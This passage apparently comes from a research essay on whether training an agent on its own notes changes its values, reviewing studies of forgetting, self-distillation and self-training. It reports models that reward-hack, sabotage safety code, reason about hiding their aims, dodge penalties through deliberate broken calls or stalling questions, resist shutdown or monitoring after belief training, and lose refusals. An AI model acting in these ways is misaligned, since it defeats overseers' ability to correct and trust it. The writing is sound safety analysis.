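Rewards usually have several parts, and a minor part can determine which reading is reinforced. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this more likely. If three plans score 1 and the fourth scores 0.99, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the fourth had scored 0. Cursor dropped this division because it hugely overweights small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Cursor also penalises its model for long work, with a penalty that rises more steeply at first so that easy tasks stay quick. If the agency used a similar penalty to save computing time, the penalty would favour B, since a plan for three reserves is probably shorter than a plan for five. It could therefore affect which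 animals the agent protects.

### Staying close to the starting model

The best support for the gradualist's small steps comes from work on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on skills unrelated to the training.

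With reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated tests hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of its old ability, especially when the new task was mathematics.

To find what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test case in which a network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different policies can score perfectly. They measured forgetting on a second task, recognising items of clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the *new* task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this test case and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much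 weaker predictor.

Further experiments tested whether reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because it learns from failures or because it is on-policy. A version that used only the successes behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used failures written by another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so it was the on-policy data that kept the divergence small. The same should hold for the self-taught loops, provided they sample from the latest model each time, because the version that used only successes is such a loop.

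Supervised training can cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning if its examples are well chosen. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which fully correct set of answers was closest to the original model's behavior, and a network trained on those answers forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting seems to depend on how far training moves the model from its original behavior, whichever algorithm is used.

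They also proved that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and some assumptions about which policies the model can represent, the policy gradient leads to the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting one among those that always succeed. They point out that neural networks don't generally satisfy these assumptions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee this result for them.

The salamander example illustrates what the theorem would mean for a value. Under the budget test, the closest policy that always passes keeps the passing plans in their original proportions, 0.45 of type A to 0.08 of type B. B's share rises from 10% to 15% and then stops, because every plan now passes and the two readings earn the same reward. In the earlier filter calculation, B reached 92% after ten rounds because the pass rates stayed fixed. If plans fail for reasons the agent can learn to avoid, such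 as careless budgeting, A's pass rate catches up with B's and A mostly survives. But B keeps its advantage and continues to spread if the failures are ones no planner could foresee.

So a gradualist can fairly claim that on-policy training doesn't disturb a value without some pressure from the reward. But if the agent works with its notes file open, it chooses A only 20% of the time before training begins, and the closest successful policy is close to that starting policy. Training's tendency to stay near the starting policy, which preserves an old value in a fresh model, would also preserve a rebinding the agent made an hour earlier.

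These tests also measure skills rather than the values at issue. The language models were tested on general knowledge, common sense, instruction-following, programming and resistance to popular misconceptions. None of these tests would detect a change in how a model interprets "protect every species". Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a shift on the new task damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

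### Rewarded cheating and what it spreads to

In the salamander example, training changes one preference. Real training can change much more, as Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. They did this through either synthetic training documents or the model's prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the tricks worked on them.

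The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also misbehaved in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, and when asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers. As a coding agent working on the code for the researchers' own safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

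Preventing the cheating stopped the misalignment from spreading, and so did more varied safety training. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, used a single line in the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

A plausible explanation is that the reward strengthens the behavior that earned it, and the prompt changes what that behavior is. With the extra line, a model that cheats is following instructions, whereas without it the model is acting against its developers' wishes, and training strengthens a general readiness to do so. This fits the earlier honest-code experiment, where the effect of training also depended on whether the prompt that encouraged cheating stayed in place.

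A separate study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found the same pattern. Misalignment rose when a model started to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models given an inoculating prompt during reinforcement learning scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. The study also tried to train a similar message into the weights, using synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The trained model expressed this belief far more often than the original did, even in debates and under adversarial prompting, but the belief didn't protect it from misalignment as the prompt did.

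Developers should be careful with fixes like these because, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide the problem behind contextual triggers. A model may then pass the usual tests and still misbehave when its context resembles its training.

This may not fully apply to a rebinding, because the salamander agent argues for B openly, and an honest mistake about what the agency wanted may not carry the same associations as cheating. But rewarding the agent's plans could strengthen something broader than B, such as a habit of deciding for itself what an instruction was for. If the agency did want B for this mountain range, the inoculation results suggest that it should say so in the training prompt. The agent would then be rewarded for following an instruction, and would have less reason to learn that it may rewrite instructions.

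### Systems that learn from their own use

Some companies already retrain deployed models on what happens when people use them. Cursor began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of Tab's reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if Tab suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so Tab should make one only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. To keep the training on-policy, Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

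Cursor later extended the method to Composer, the coding agent with the five-hour update cycle mentioned earlier. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and runs tests before release. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

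Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failing a task by making a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

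The second case is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to ask before it reinterprets a goal. The conservation agency needs the agent to ask questions like "do you want every population kept, or the most variety?" But a badly balanced reward can teach the agent to ask questions to avoid work, and the obvious correction discourages useful questions too. Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users want things done and each hack amounts to a bug report. This is convincing for code that doesn't run, but less convincing for a plan that looks fine to a busy official and lets two populations die out over thirty years.

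Cursor's account of Composer dates from March 2026, so it's unclear whether the five-hour cycle was still running at the end of the year. Other developers have built similar loops. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* describes a fleet of robots that upload their successes, failures and human corrections to a central learner, which periodically sends them all an updated policy. In November, InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reported that Microsoft's platform could use records of an agent's work to propose changes to the agent's instructions, skills and model, though the optimizer and training options were still in preview. So retraining on live trajectories was in commercial use during 2026, but public evidence doesn't show that it had become routine for general-purpose assistants.

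*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a research system, shows what such a loop might learn from an ordinary user. It trains a personal agent on how its user reacts to each response. After each turn, a grading model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and scores the response +1, −1 or 0. Each message gets only one response, so there is no group to compare it against, and the score itself serves as the advantage. If the reply contains a useful correction, the grader condenses it into a hint, and the agent with the hint in its prompt becomes a teacher for the agent without it. This second method is context distillation, with a hint from one user's correction as the context.

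One of the simulated users was a student who wanted help with homework without showing any sign of having used AI. The student counted bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers as signs, and asked for a revision whenever one appeared. The agent passed the test if its first response in a new session, before the student had mentioned any preference, had none of these signs three sessions in a row. Another simulated user was a teaching assistant who graded the homework, and a third was a teacher who commented on it.

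| Average number of sessions needed | All three users share one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 |

Training worked faster when all three shared a model. A memory system that left the weights unchanged took the student about 13 sessions whether or not they shared a model, which was faster than training separate models but slower than training a shared one. Shared training updated the same weights for both making homework look human and grading it.

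*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in Subramani and Arike's sequence, cites the student as an example of training in an environment with poor incentives. A company can remove tasks that reward bad conduct before release, but after release the agent meets tasks that, by default, nobody has selected with alignment in mind. The essay compares this to how people whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time.

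It is less clear what the agent learned about the student. It may have learned only to write plainly, or it may have learned to help people hide things from their teachers. Both lessons fit every session and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one, as in the first row of the gradient table. The experiment measured formatting and didn't test whether the agent had become more willing to deceive in general.

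A grader that reads only the next reply would be even less use to the conservation agency, because when the salamander agent writes in its notes that the goal is now genetic variety, the next reply is just a message that the file was saved. Wang and colleagues don't train on turns that organise the agent's memory, so the note itself would get no credit, but later turns that rely on it still would if they went smoothly. They also warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison a model that learns this way, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data. Such a filter would probably let the student's messages through, since a request for fewer bullet points looks harmless.

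## When a belief is trained into the weights, do preferences change with it?

As with the homework agent, it is unclear what a model has really learned after a discovery is trained into its weights. After training on its notes, the salamander agent will tell anyone who asks that the five species are really a continuum. It might have learned little more than that sentence, or it might now plan for every group of animals in terms of continua rather than separate species. The more of the model's thinking the idea affects, the more likely it is to change what the model pursues.

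### An isolated answer or a new way of thinking

Fine-tuning on a statement can teach a model little beyond that statement. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared what Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer from facts in its context with what it could infer after fine-tuning on the same facts. The facts were fictional, so the model couldn't have seen them before.

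One set of sentences describes imaginary celebrities, for example by naming a person and then the film they directed. In the test, the model is given the description and has to supply the name. With all the sentences in its context, the model made almost no mistakes. After fine-tuning on them, it scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence.

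A larger test used a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations were real, but nonsense words replaced all the nouns, adjectives and verbs. The model might read that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), and then be asked whether gruds are rony. Lampinen and colleagues spread these facts over 2,200 short documents. Putting the documents in context again worked better than fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin than before. Fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance even on reversed statements, probably because other facts in the documents pointed to the same answer.

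The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents stated only the parent category. The model had to infer everything else from that, and it did poorly even with the documents in its context. Of these tests, this one is probably the closest to learning a new ontology from a bare statement of it.

Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents, write out what followed from them, and add those inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked better than putting the documents in context. They tested only one model, and the nonsense words may have made some tasks harder than they would be in ordinary language. But an agent writes out such inferences without being asked. Its salamander notes include the finding that the populations grade into one another, along with what the agent thought followed, including the move from reading A (keep every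 population) to reading B (maximise genetic variety). Fine-tuning on the finding alone might leave the agent's conservation plans much as they were. Adding the inferences makes a change more likely, whether or not they are sound.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found the same gap with more natural material. They wrote 75 invented but plausible news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events, with five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. In one item, the "addiplication" of x and y is defined as (x + y) · y, and the model has to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters answered well when the news was in context and badly after fine-tuning on it.

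Training on paraphrases of the news helped little. The best method was to have the model write questions about a news item, answer them with the item in context, and then train on the questions and answers without the item. In mathematics and coding, this brought the larger models close to their performance with the news in context, but a wide gap remained in the other subjects.

The news had to be left out of the training conversations. When Park and colleagues kept it at the start of each one, the model learned almost nothing from the answers that followed. They call this contextual shadowing, and it probably happens because the news makes the answers unsurprising. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability p = σ(s). The loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to s is −(1 − p). Without the news, p might be 0.1, which gives a gradient of size 0.9. With the news, p might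 be 0.98, which gives a gradient of size 0.02, 45 times smaller.

So developers who fine-tuned on the salamander agent's sessions with the notes file still in context would move little of the file's content into the weights. To move more, they would have to remove the notes before training. The honest-code experiment went wrong at this same step, when a model trained without its original prompt picked up the habits of thought that the prompt had produced.

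### How firmly a trained belief holds

A model can use a claim in many tasks and still drop it as soon as someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured the depth of a belief in three ways: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for other things it takes to be true.

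They chose 24 false claims, ranging from the plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They tried three ways of implanting each claim in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The first was a system prompt, the most persuasive of 20 written by another model. The second was a direct edit to the weights. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

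Direct editing worked badly, but the prompt and the documents both affected related tasks. For the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, for instance, these tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

The difference appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the claim, either by warning the model that its training had included something false or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on the documents mostly kept it and often tried to convince the opposing model. Extra reasoning made no consistent difference in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, which seldom changed its position once it had taken a side early in its reasoning.

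Training implanted absurd claims less firmly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but flagged it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes could do this for all but the most plausible claims.

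The salamander continuum is plausible and, in the example, true, so training will probably implant it deeply. While it exists only in the notes, an official who disputes it might be able to change the agent's mind, but that would be much harder after thorough training. It is less certain that B would become as hard to change, because Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts and say they didn't test normative beliefs. A firmly held belief may also have less influence than expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, for example, the trained belief about reward hacking didn't prevent misalignment.

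### Models trained to say they are conscious

Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, tested more directly whether a new belief brings new preferences with it. They worked mainly with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate stage of reasoning and normally denies being conscious. They fine-tuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which the assistant says it is conscious and has feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They took no position on whether the model is conscious or has feelings. Then they tested it for 20 preferences that the training data didn't mention, such as those about survival, moral status and the monitoring of a model's reasoning.

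The trained model's preferences shifted most on self-preservation, autonomy and privacy of thought. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which the original model never did. It also asked for more independence and lasting memory, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Chua and colleagues saw no clear change in its attitude to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or in whether it wanted a physical body.

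The researchers also trained comparison models to say that they were not conscious, that they were conscious humans, or that they ran on a toaster. The toaster model behaved much like the original, so training a model on short, odd answers about itself wasn't enough to produce the effect.

Some of the shift carried over into the model's actions. In one test, a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for analysing AI systems' reasoning for safety purposes. The trained model sometimes added clauses limiting this surveillance. It did so openly, and only because it had been asked to contribute.

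Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but by less. Chua and colleagues also gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt telling it to act as if it were conscious. Its preferences generally moved the same way, and much further than with fine-tuning. This is compatible with the finding that prompts implant beliefs only shallowly, because a large effect can still collapse under challenge. The prompting result suggests that the salamander agent with its notes open may favour B more strongly than the version trained on them.

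These are mostly stated preferences, and a model that talks about wanting autonomy may never act to get it. The trained models remained largely aligned. They did tasks that they said conflicted with their preferences, didn't sabotage any, and expressed more empathy towards people. In one of ten prompt settings in a misalignment test, the model sometimes said it wanted unlimited autonomy, which it would use to keep helping users. One reader of the study suspected that GPT-4.1 might be an unusual model, and that training a model to talk about itself on one subject may simply make it more willing to do so on others. The same reader noticed that DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no effect on most of the questions about safety research, and that the error bars were based on only six observations.

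Even so, the result matters for the gradualist argument. The preferences changed along with the belief, in ways most developers wouldn't want, although nothing in the training data rewarded a wish to survive or penalised monitoring.

### Role-play, association or inference

A claim about consciousness might change a model's attitude to monitoring by making the model more like the people whose writing it learned from. Humans are conscious, and they want to survive and to keep their thoughts private. However, the trained GPT-4.1 always called itself an AI when asked, and the model trained to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently. One might also expect a model that had simply become more human to want a body.

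Role-play is another possible explanation. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the study, described how this could work in an interview with Qureshi (2026) about models that turn broadly malicious after narrow training. He said that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays, and that the model settles on one that is likely given everything it has read. In one experiment, his team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as a favourite composer, that together fit Adolf Hitler. The model then called itself Hitler and gave Hitler's political views, which were not in the training data. GPT-4.1 might likewise be playing a conscious AI as it appears in fiction and online debate.

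The model may instead infer the new preferences from its new belief. One reader argued that most of them follow in a single step, because people widely connect consciousness with moral worth, and a being with moral worth has a claim to life, privacy and some independence. Chua agreed that most of the results fit such expectations, but pointed out that models differ. Claude Opus 4.0 expresses uncertainty about whether it is conscious without any extra training, but it expresses less desire for autonomy than the trained GPT-4.1 does. If models simply inferred these preferences from a shared belief, we wouldn't expect that difference, although Anthropic may have trained Claude's attitude separately.

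An experiment with a different set of beliefs helps to separate these accounts. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a theory in clinical psychology that one core belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts, copes and explains events. They wrote replies to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who feels worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who feels the opposite of one of these. The replies almost never named the belief. They trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on the replies for one belief at a time.

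Wu and colleagues then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item described a situation and offered six responses, one for each belief, and they looked at types of response that the training hadn't covered. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as expected by chance. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 31–41% of the time. The trained belief gained more than others of the same tone, so a general shift towards gloom or cheerfulness didn't explain the increase. Resemblance between the answers and the training text didn't explain it either. But when Wu and colleagues described the belief in a prompt instead, resemblance to the text accounted for nearly all of the prompt's effect. So training seems to have installed something more general than the prompt did, at least for these beliefs.

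Behaviour changed as well. When asked factual questions they had previously answered correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" as models trained on the opposite belief.

This bears on Chua's question of whether training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning would also make it claim to be conscious. Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions, and the models also acquired the belief behind them. If that holds more widely, training the salamander agent on plans that give up populations could also instill a general belief that populations don't matter much, even if the plans never state it. Presenting the text differently would only partly prevent this. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet instead of as the model's own replies, the spread from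 reactions to belief fell by about half in one Llama model, from 22.0 to 11.2 percentage points.

In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used reinforcement learning to make five small models express feelings, with each model grading its own answers. The criteria for a good answer included a wish to go on existing, so the experiment trained that preference directly and can't show whether it would have followed from a belief.

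Which account is right may not matter much for consolidation. A model might infer B from the continuum, associate the two, or play a biologist who holds both views. In each case, the preference comes from what the model has read about people with such beliefs, not from the agency.

### Distilling the prompted model

The conscious-claiming experiment doesn't test consolidation, because the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers they had prepared to contradict what it normally says, rather than on its own answers. One reader thought this mismatch might cause the wide spread of new preferences. The reader proposed using a system prompt to make GPT-4.1 answer the same questions as a conscious AI, then training it on those answers without the prompt. This is a simple form of context distillation, and much closer to what would happen to the salamander agent.

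Chua ran the experiment and reported the result in the same discussion. With the same settings and number of examples, training the model on its own answers changed its preferences more than training it on the original data had. The result surprised both the reader and Chua. The system prompt alone still had the strongest effect.

Chua attributes this to the model's own answers being longer and saying more about consciousness and emotion. If so, the amount of text about the idea mattered, and where the text came from may have mattered little. Longer answers also leave room for stray remarks about shutdown or surveillance. Chua had warned that such remarks would defeat the point of the experiment, because they would put the preferences it was supposed to leave out into the training data. A better-controlled version would match the answers for length and remove all such remarks. But agents'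 notes and reasoning also tend to be long and repeat their main idea many times, so the uncontrolled version may better show what consolidation would do in practice.

It still differs importantly from consolidation, because the prompt ordered GPT-4.1 to say that it was conscious. The model hadn't changed its view after examining evidence, and it had no earlier goal whose meaning depended on whether it was conscious.

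### Changing what "I" refers to

The closest thing to a deliberately built ontological shift is a change in what a model means by "I". In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models to use "I" to mean a particular set of weights, one running process, a whole family of models, a goal, or a set of preferences. The meaning matters because deleting a model's weights might destroy the model or only retire one member of a series, depending on what the model is.

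Hao and Ho used 1,200 short dialogues for each version. The dialogues describe what the model is, what would count as the same individual, and what would end it. For example, the weights version is taught that it ends when its weights no longer exist anywhere. They removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a preference, a value judgement or a claim to consciousness, and had a separate model check the result. Then they gave the models choices. In one scenario, a maintainer proposes to end one thing permanently, such as the weights or the running process, and the model approves or refuses. In another, only three of five things can be carried over to a new system, and the model ranks them.

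The table gives the change from the untrained models in percentage points, averaged over all five models. The ranking scenario had no exact match for the running process or the family, so Hao and Ho used stored conversations and old checkpoints instead.

| What "I" refers to | Refuses to end it | Ranks it first | Keeps it among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +74 | +54 |
| Running process | +52 | +45 | +32 |
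| Model family | +27 | +55 | +71 |
| Goal | +8 | +46 | +11 |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 | +26 |

The trained models seem to have kept a reluctance to be ended and attached it to whatever they had learned to call themselves. They didn't become more self-protective in general. Of the 20 changes in how often they refused to end something *other* than their trained self, 14 were decreases. The family version, for instance, became 17 to 35 points less likely to object to any other loss. The models wouldn't show this pattern if they were playing a generic AI that fears for its life.

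A further test supports this. Hao and Ho proposed shutting down the model, deleting its weights, and giving its work to a replacement. The version with the belief trained into its weights agreed 74% of the time when the replacement was an identical copy and 18% when it was an unrelated model. The rates for the untrained models were 47% and 58%. The training data contained no decisions of this kind, so the model had to apply its definition to a new case, and it usually did so correctly.

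A gradualist should find this encouraging, because a preference moved to a new object when the ontology changed, with no value signal in training to guide it. But this happened in all five versions, so which object the model ended up protecting depended entirely on what the researchers had written. The dialogues also supplied most of the rebinding, since a model that has learned exactly what would end it only needs to apply a reluctance it already has. The equivalent for the salamander agent would be teaching it that a species *is* its genetic variety and dies out when that variety is lost. Anyone who taught the agent that would have chosen B for it, whereas in the example the agent chose B by itself.

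Hao and Ho's models wrote part of their own training text. Each produced the reasoning that led up to its answers, because training on answers with empty reasoning tends to damage a model's ability to reason. But each was reasoning towards a definition it had been given.

### The experiment that is still missing

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which a model works out a new ontology from evidence, developers train it on what it wrote, and someone then checks what became of an older value. The pieces exist, and the salamander case shows how they might fit together. Researchers could take a model with a measured preference for A and give it genome data for an invented group of animals, so that it couldn't know the answer from pretraining. They could then train copies of it on three kinds of notes, with the notes removed from the context:

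- notes that describe the continuum and argue for B,
- notes that describe the continuum and argue for A,
- notes that describe the continuum and don't mention what to protect.

The copies trained on notes containing arguments for a reading would show how much of that choice survives training. The copies trained on biology alone are more interesting. Suppose the original model chooses A 90% of the time. If these copies still do so after learning to treat the animals as a continuum, training has put the new ontology into the weights without changing the old value. If they drop to 50%, the new ontology has changed the value even though the training data contained no arguments for the change, and deleting the agent's arguments for B wouldn't be enough to protect the old value.

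The notes on biology would have to come from sessions in which the agent had not yet chosen a reading. Otherwise, subliminal learning might pass on its preference even through notes that never mention one. The researchers would also need to train other copies on equally long notes about animals that do fall into separate species, because fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's preferences a little. They should have the copies answer questions and also spend a limited budget, since a model that still says every population matters might fund only three of the five.

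## Do values drift over repeated rounds of self-training, and can they be held in place?

An agent that stays in use will make many discoveries, so its developers may consolidate many times, each time starting from the model the last round produced. Small shifts could then add up. Suppose the salamander agent initially chooses reading A (keep every population) 90% of the time, and each round of training lowers that figure by a fiftieth of its current value. The first round takes it to 88.2%, a drop that would be easy to miss, but after 50 rounds it is about 33%.

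There don't seem to be any published measurements of this kind of drift in a preference like A. The closest evidence is about safety behaviour, such as refusing to write malware, and about ordinary skills.

### Refusals after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after self-training. Four of the models came from Absolute-Zero, a method that needs no outside data because one model both invents coding problems and solves them, and a program runs the code to check each answer. The model earns rewards for setting problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly.

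The researchers then gave the models harmful requests, without any tricks to get round their safeguards. HarmBench has 400 such requests, HEx-PHI has 300 and SALAD-Bench has about 21,000. For these three benchmarks, the table shows the percentage of responses that a judging model counted as safe, before and after self-training. The last column shows the percentage of 160 requests for malicious code that the model refused.

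| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every safety score fell. The losses on the general tests were 3 to 12 points, but the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 malicious coding requests to refusing one, perhaps because its training had just rewarded it for writing whatever code a problem called for. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, so a developer who measured only ability would have missed the drop in refusals.

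In a separate run of 200 training steps, Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps and found that it declined gradually. The decline in the 50-round example is also gradual, so no single update looks like the cause.

Two of the starting models were base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant, so their safeguards may have been unusually weak. But there was a similar decline in SEAgent, which controls a computer and started from a model that had already had preference training. SEAgent chooses its own practice tasks based on its recent mistakes. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. For example, the original agent refused to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, while the self-trained one opened the editing program and began the task. Unsafe actions rose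 from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in a category involving CAPTCHA tests.

Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions that the smaller coding model had written, so bad training data doesn't seem to explain its decline in safety. They then fine-tuned the original model on only the correct solutions, much as a self-taught reasoning loop would. Its HarmBench safety score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, lower than the 63.5% measured after reinforcement learning. They suspect that pressure to do well at the task weakens the safeguards, though they call the experiment preliminary. The saved solutions also came from many later versions of the model, so they were off-policy for the original model.

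Further training repaired some of the damage. The researchers gave the self-trained Qwen2.5-7B extra preference training on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety, and its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%. Across the 400 requests, self-training had reduced the number of safe responses by 18, and the extra training raised it by 13. Shao and colleagues consider this insufficient, and point out that it needs outside data and human supervision, which self-training was supposed to avoid. Safety can also decline without weight updates. A much larger coding agent's refusal rate on malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% just from reading strategies it had stored from earlier tasks.

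*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the concern to models that repeatedly distil themselves on harmless data. But self-training can also improve safety if its rewards depend partly on conduct. Gatys and Cheng (2026), in *SIGMA*, had a model practise on alignment dilemmas and act as its own reward model, starting from a written specification of how models should behave. The model practised only on single chat replies, but it also behaved better as an agent. Its harmfulness score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 on one agent test, and its misalignment score from 79.1 to 3.8 on another. This supports the gradualist's demand for a value signal, which Absolute-Zero lacked because its rewards depended only on the code.

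### Why studies of forgetting disagree

Other research suggests that models can learn for a long time and lose very little. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, the on-policy method that lost 4.5 points in the earlier forgetting test. The teacher sees each question with an expert's worked example, and the student, which sees only the question, learns to answer as the teacher would. The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It kept each skill as it learned the next, while a model that imitated the experts began losing each skill as soon as training on the next one started. In separate runs on each skill, the self-distilled model's average score on six general tests barely fell.

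One reason is that a worked example changes the teacher less than one might expect. On the tool tasks, examples raised the teacher's success rate from 42% to 100%, but its answers differed from the original model's by only 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats after ordinary fine-tuning.

The method amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that comes from the context. For an answer y to a task x, with c as the added context, the implied reward is

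r(y) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x).

If c is the salamander agent's notes file, the implied reward is ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1 for B (maximise genetic variety) and ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ −1.5 for A. The notes alone determine these numbers. Shenfeld and colleagues used c from experts in their experiments and left noisy or non-expert examples to future work, so they did not test an agent's own notes.

The method also struggled when a model had to fundamentally change how it answers, such as when a model that answers directly had to learn to write out its reasoning. An ontological shift might be another such change, in which case we couldn't infer much about it from the low forgetting in these tests.

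Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found much more forgetting with a closely related self-distillation method, in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. At first, self-distillation did better than GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method described earlier. It raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But after all four subjects, the self-distilled model had fallen back to 34.4% in mathematics and scored 9.9% in tool use, compared with the original model's 48.9%. The GRPO model ended with higher scores than the original model in every category.

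These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different baselines. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with imitation, while Wang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning. Self-distillation may well cause less forgetting than imitation but more than reinforcement learning. The material differed too. When Wang and colleagues also distilled the reasoning that came before an answer, it helped in tool use, where the reasoning is short and rigid, but did harm in mathematics and science, where long reasoning contains redundant checks, formatting habits and mistaken intermediate claims. An agent's notes on several weeks of genome work are probably more like this long reasoning.

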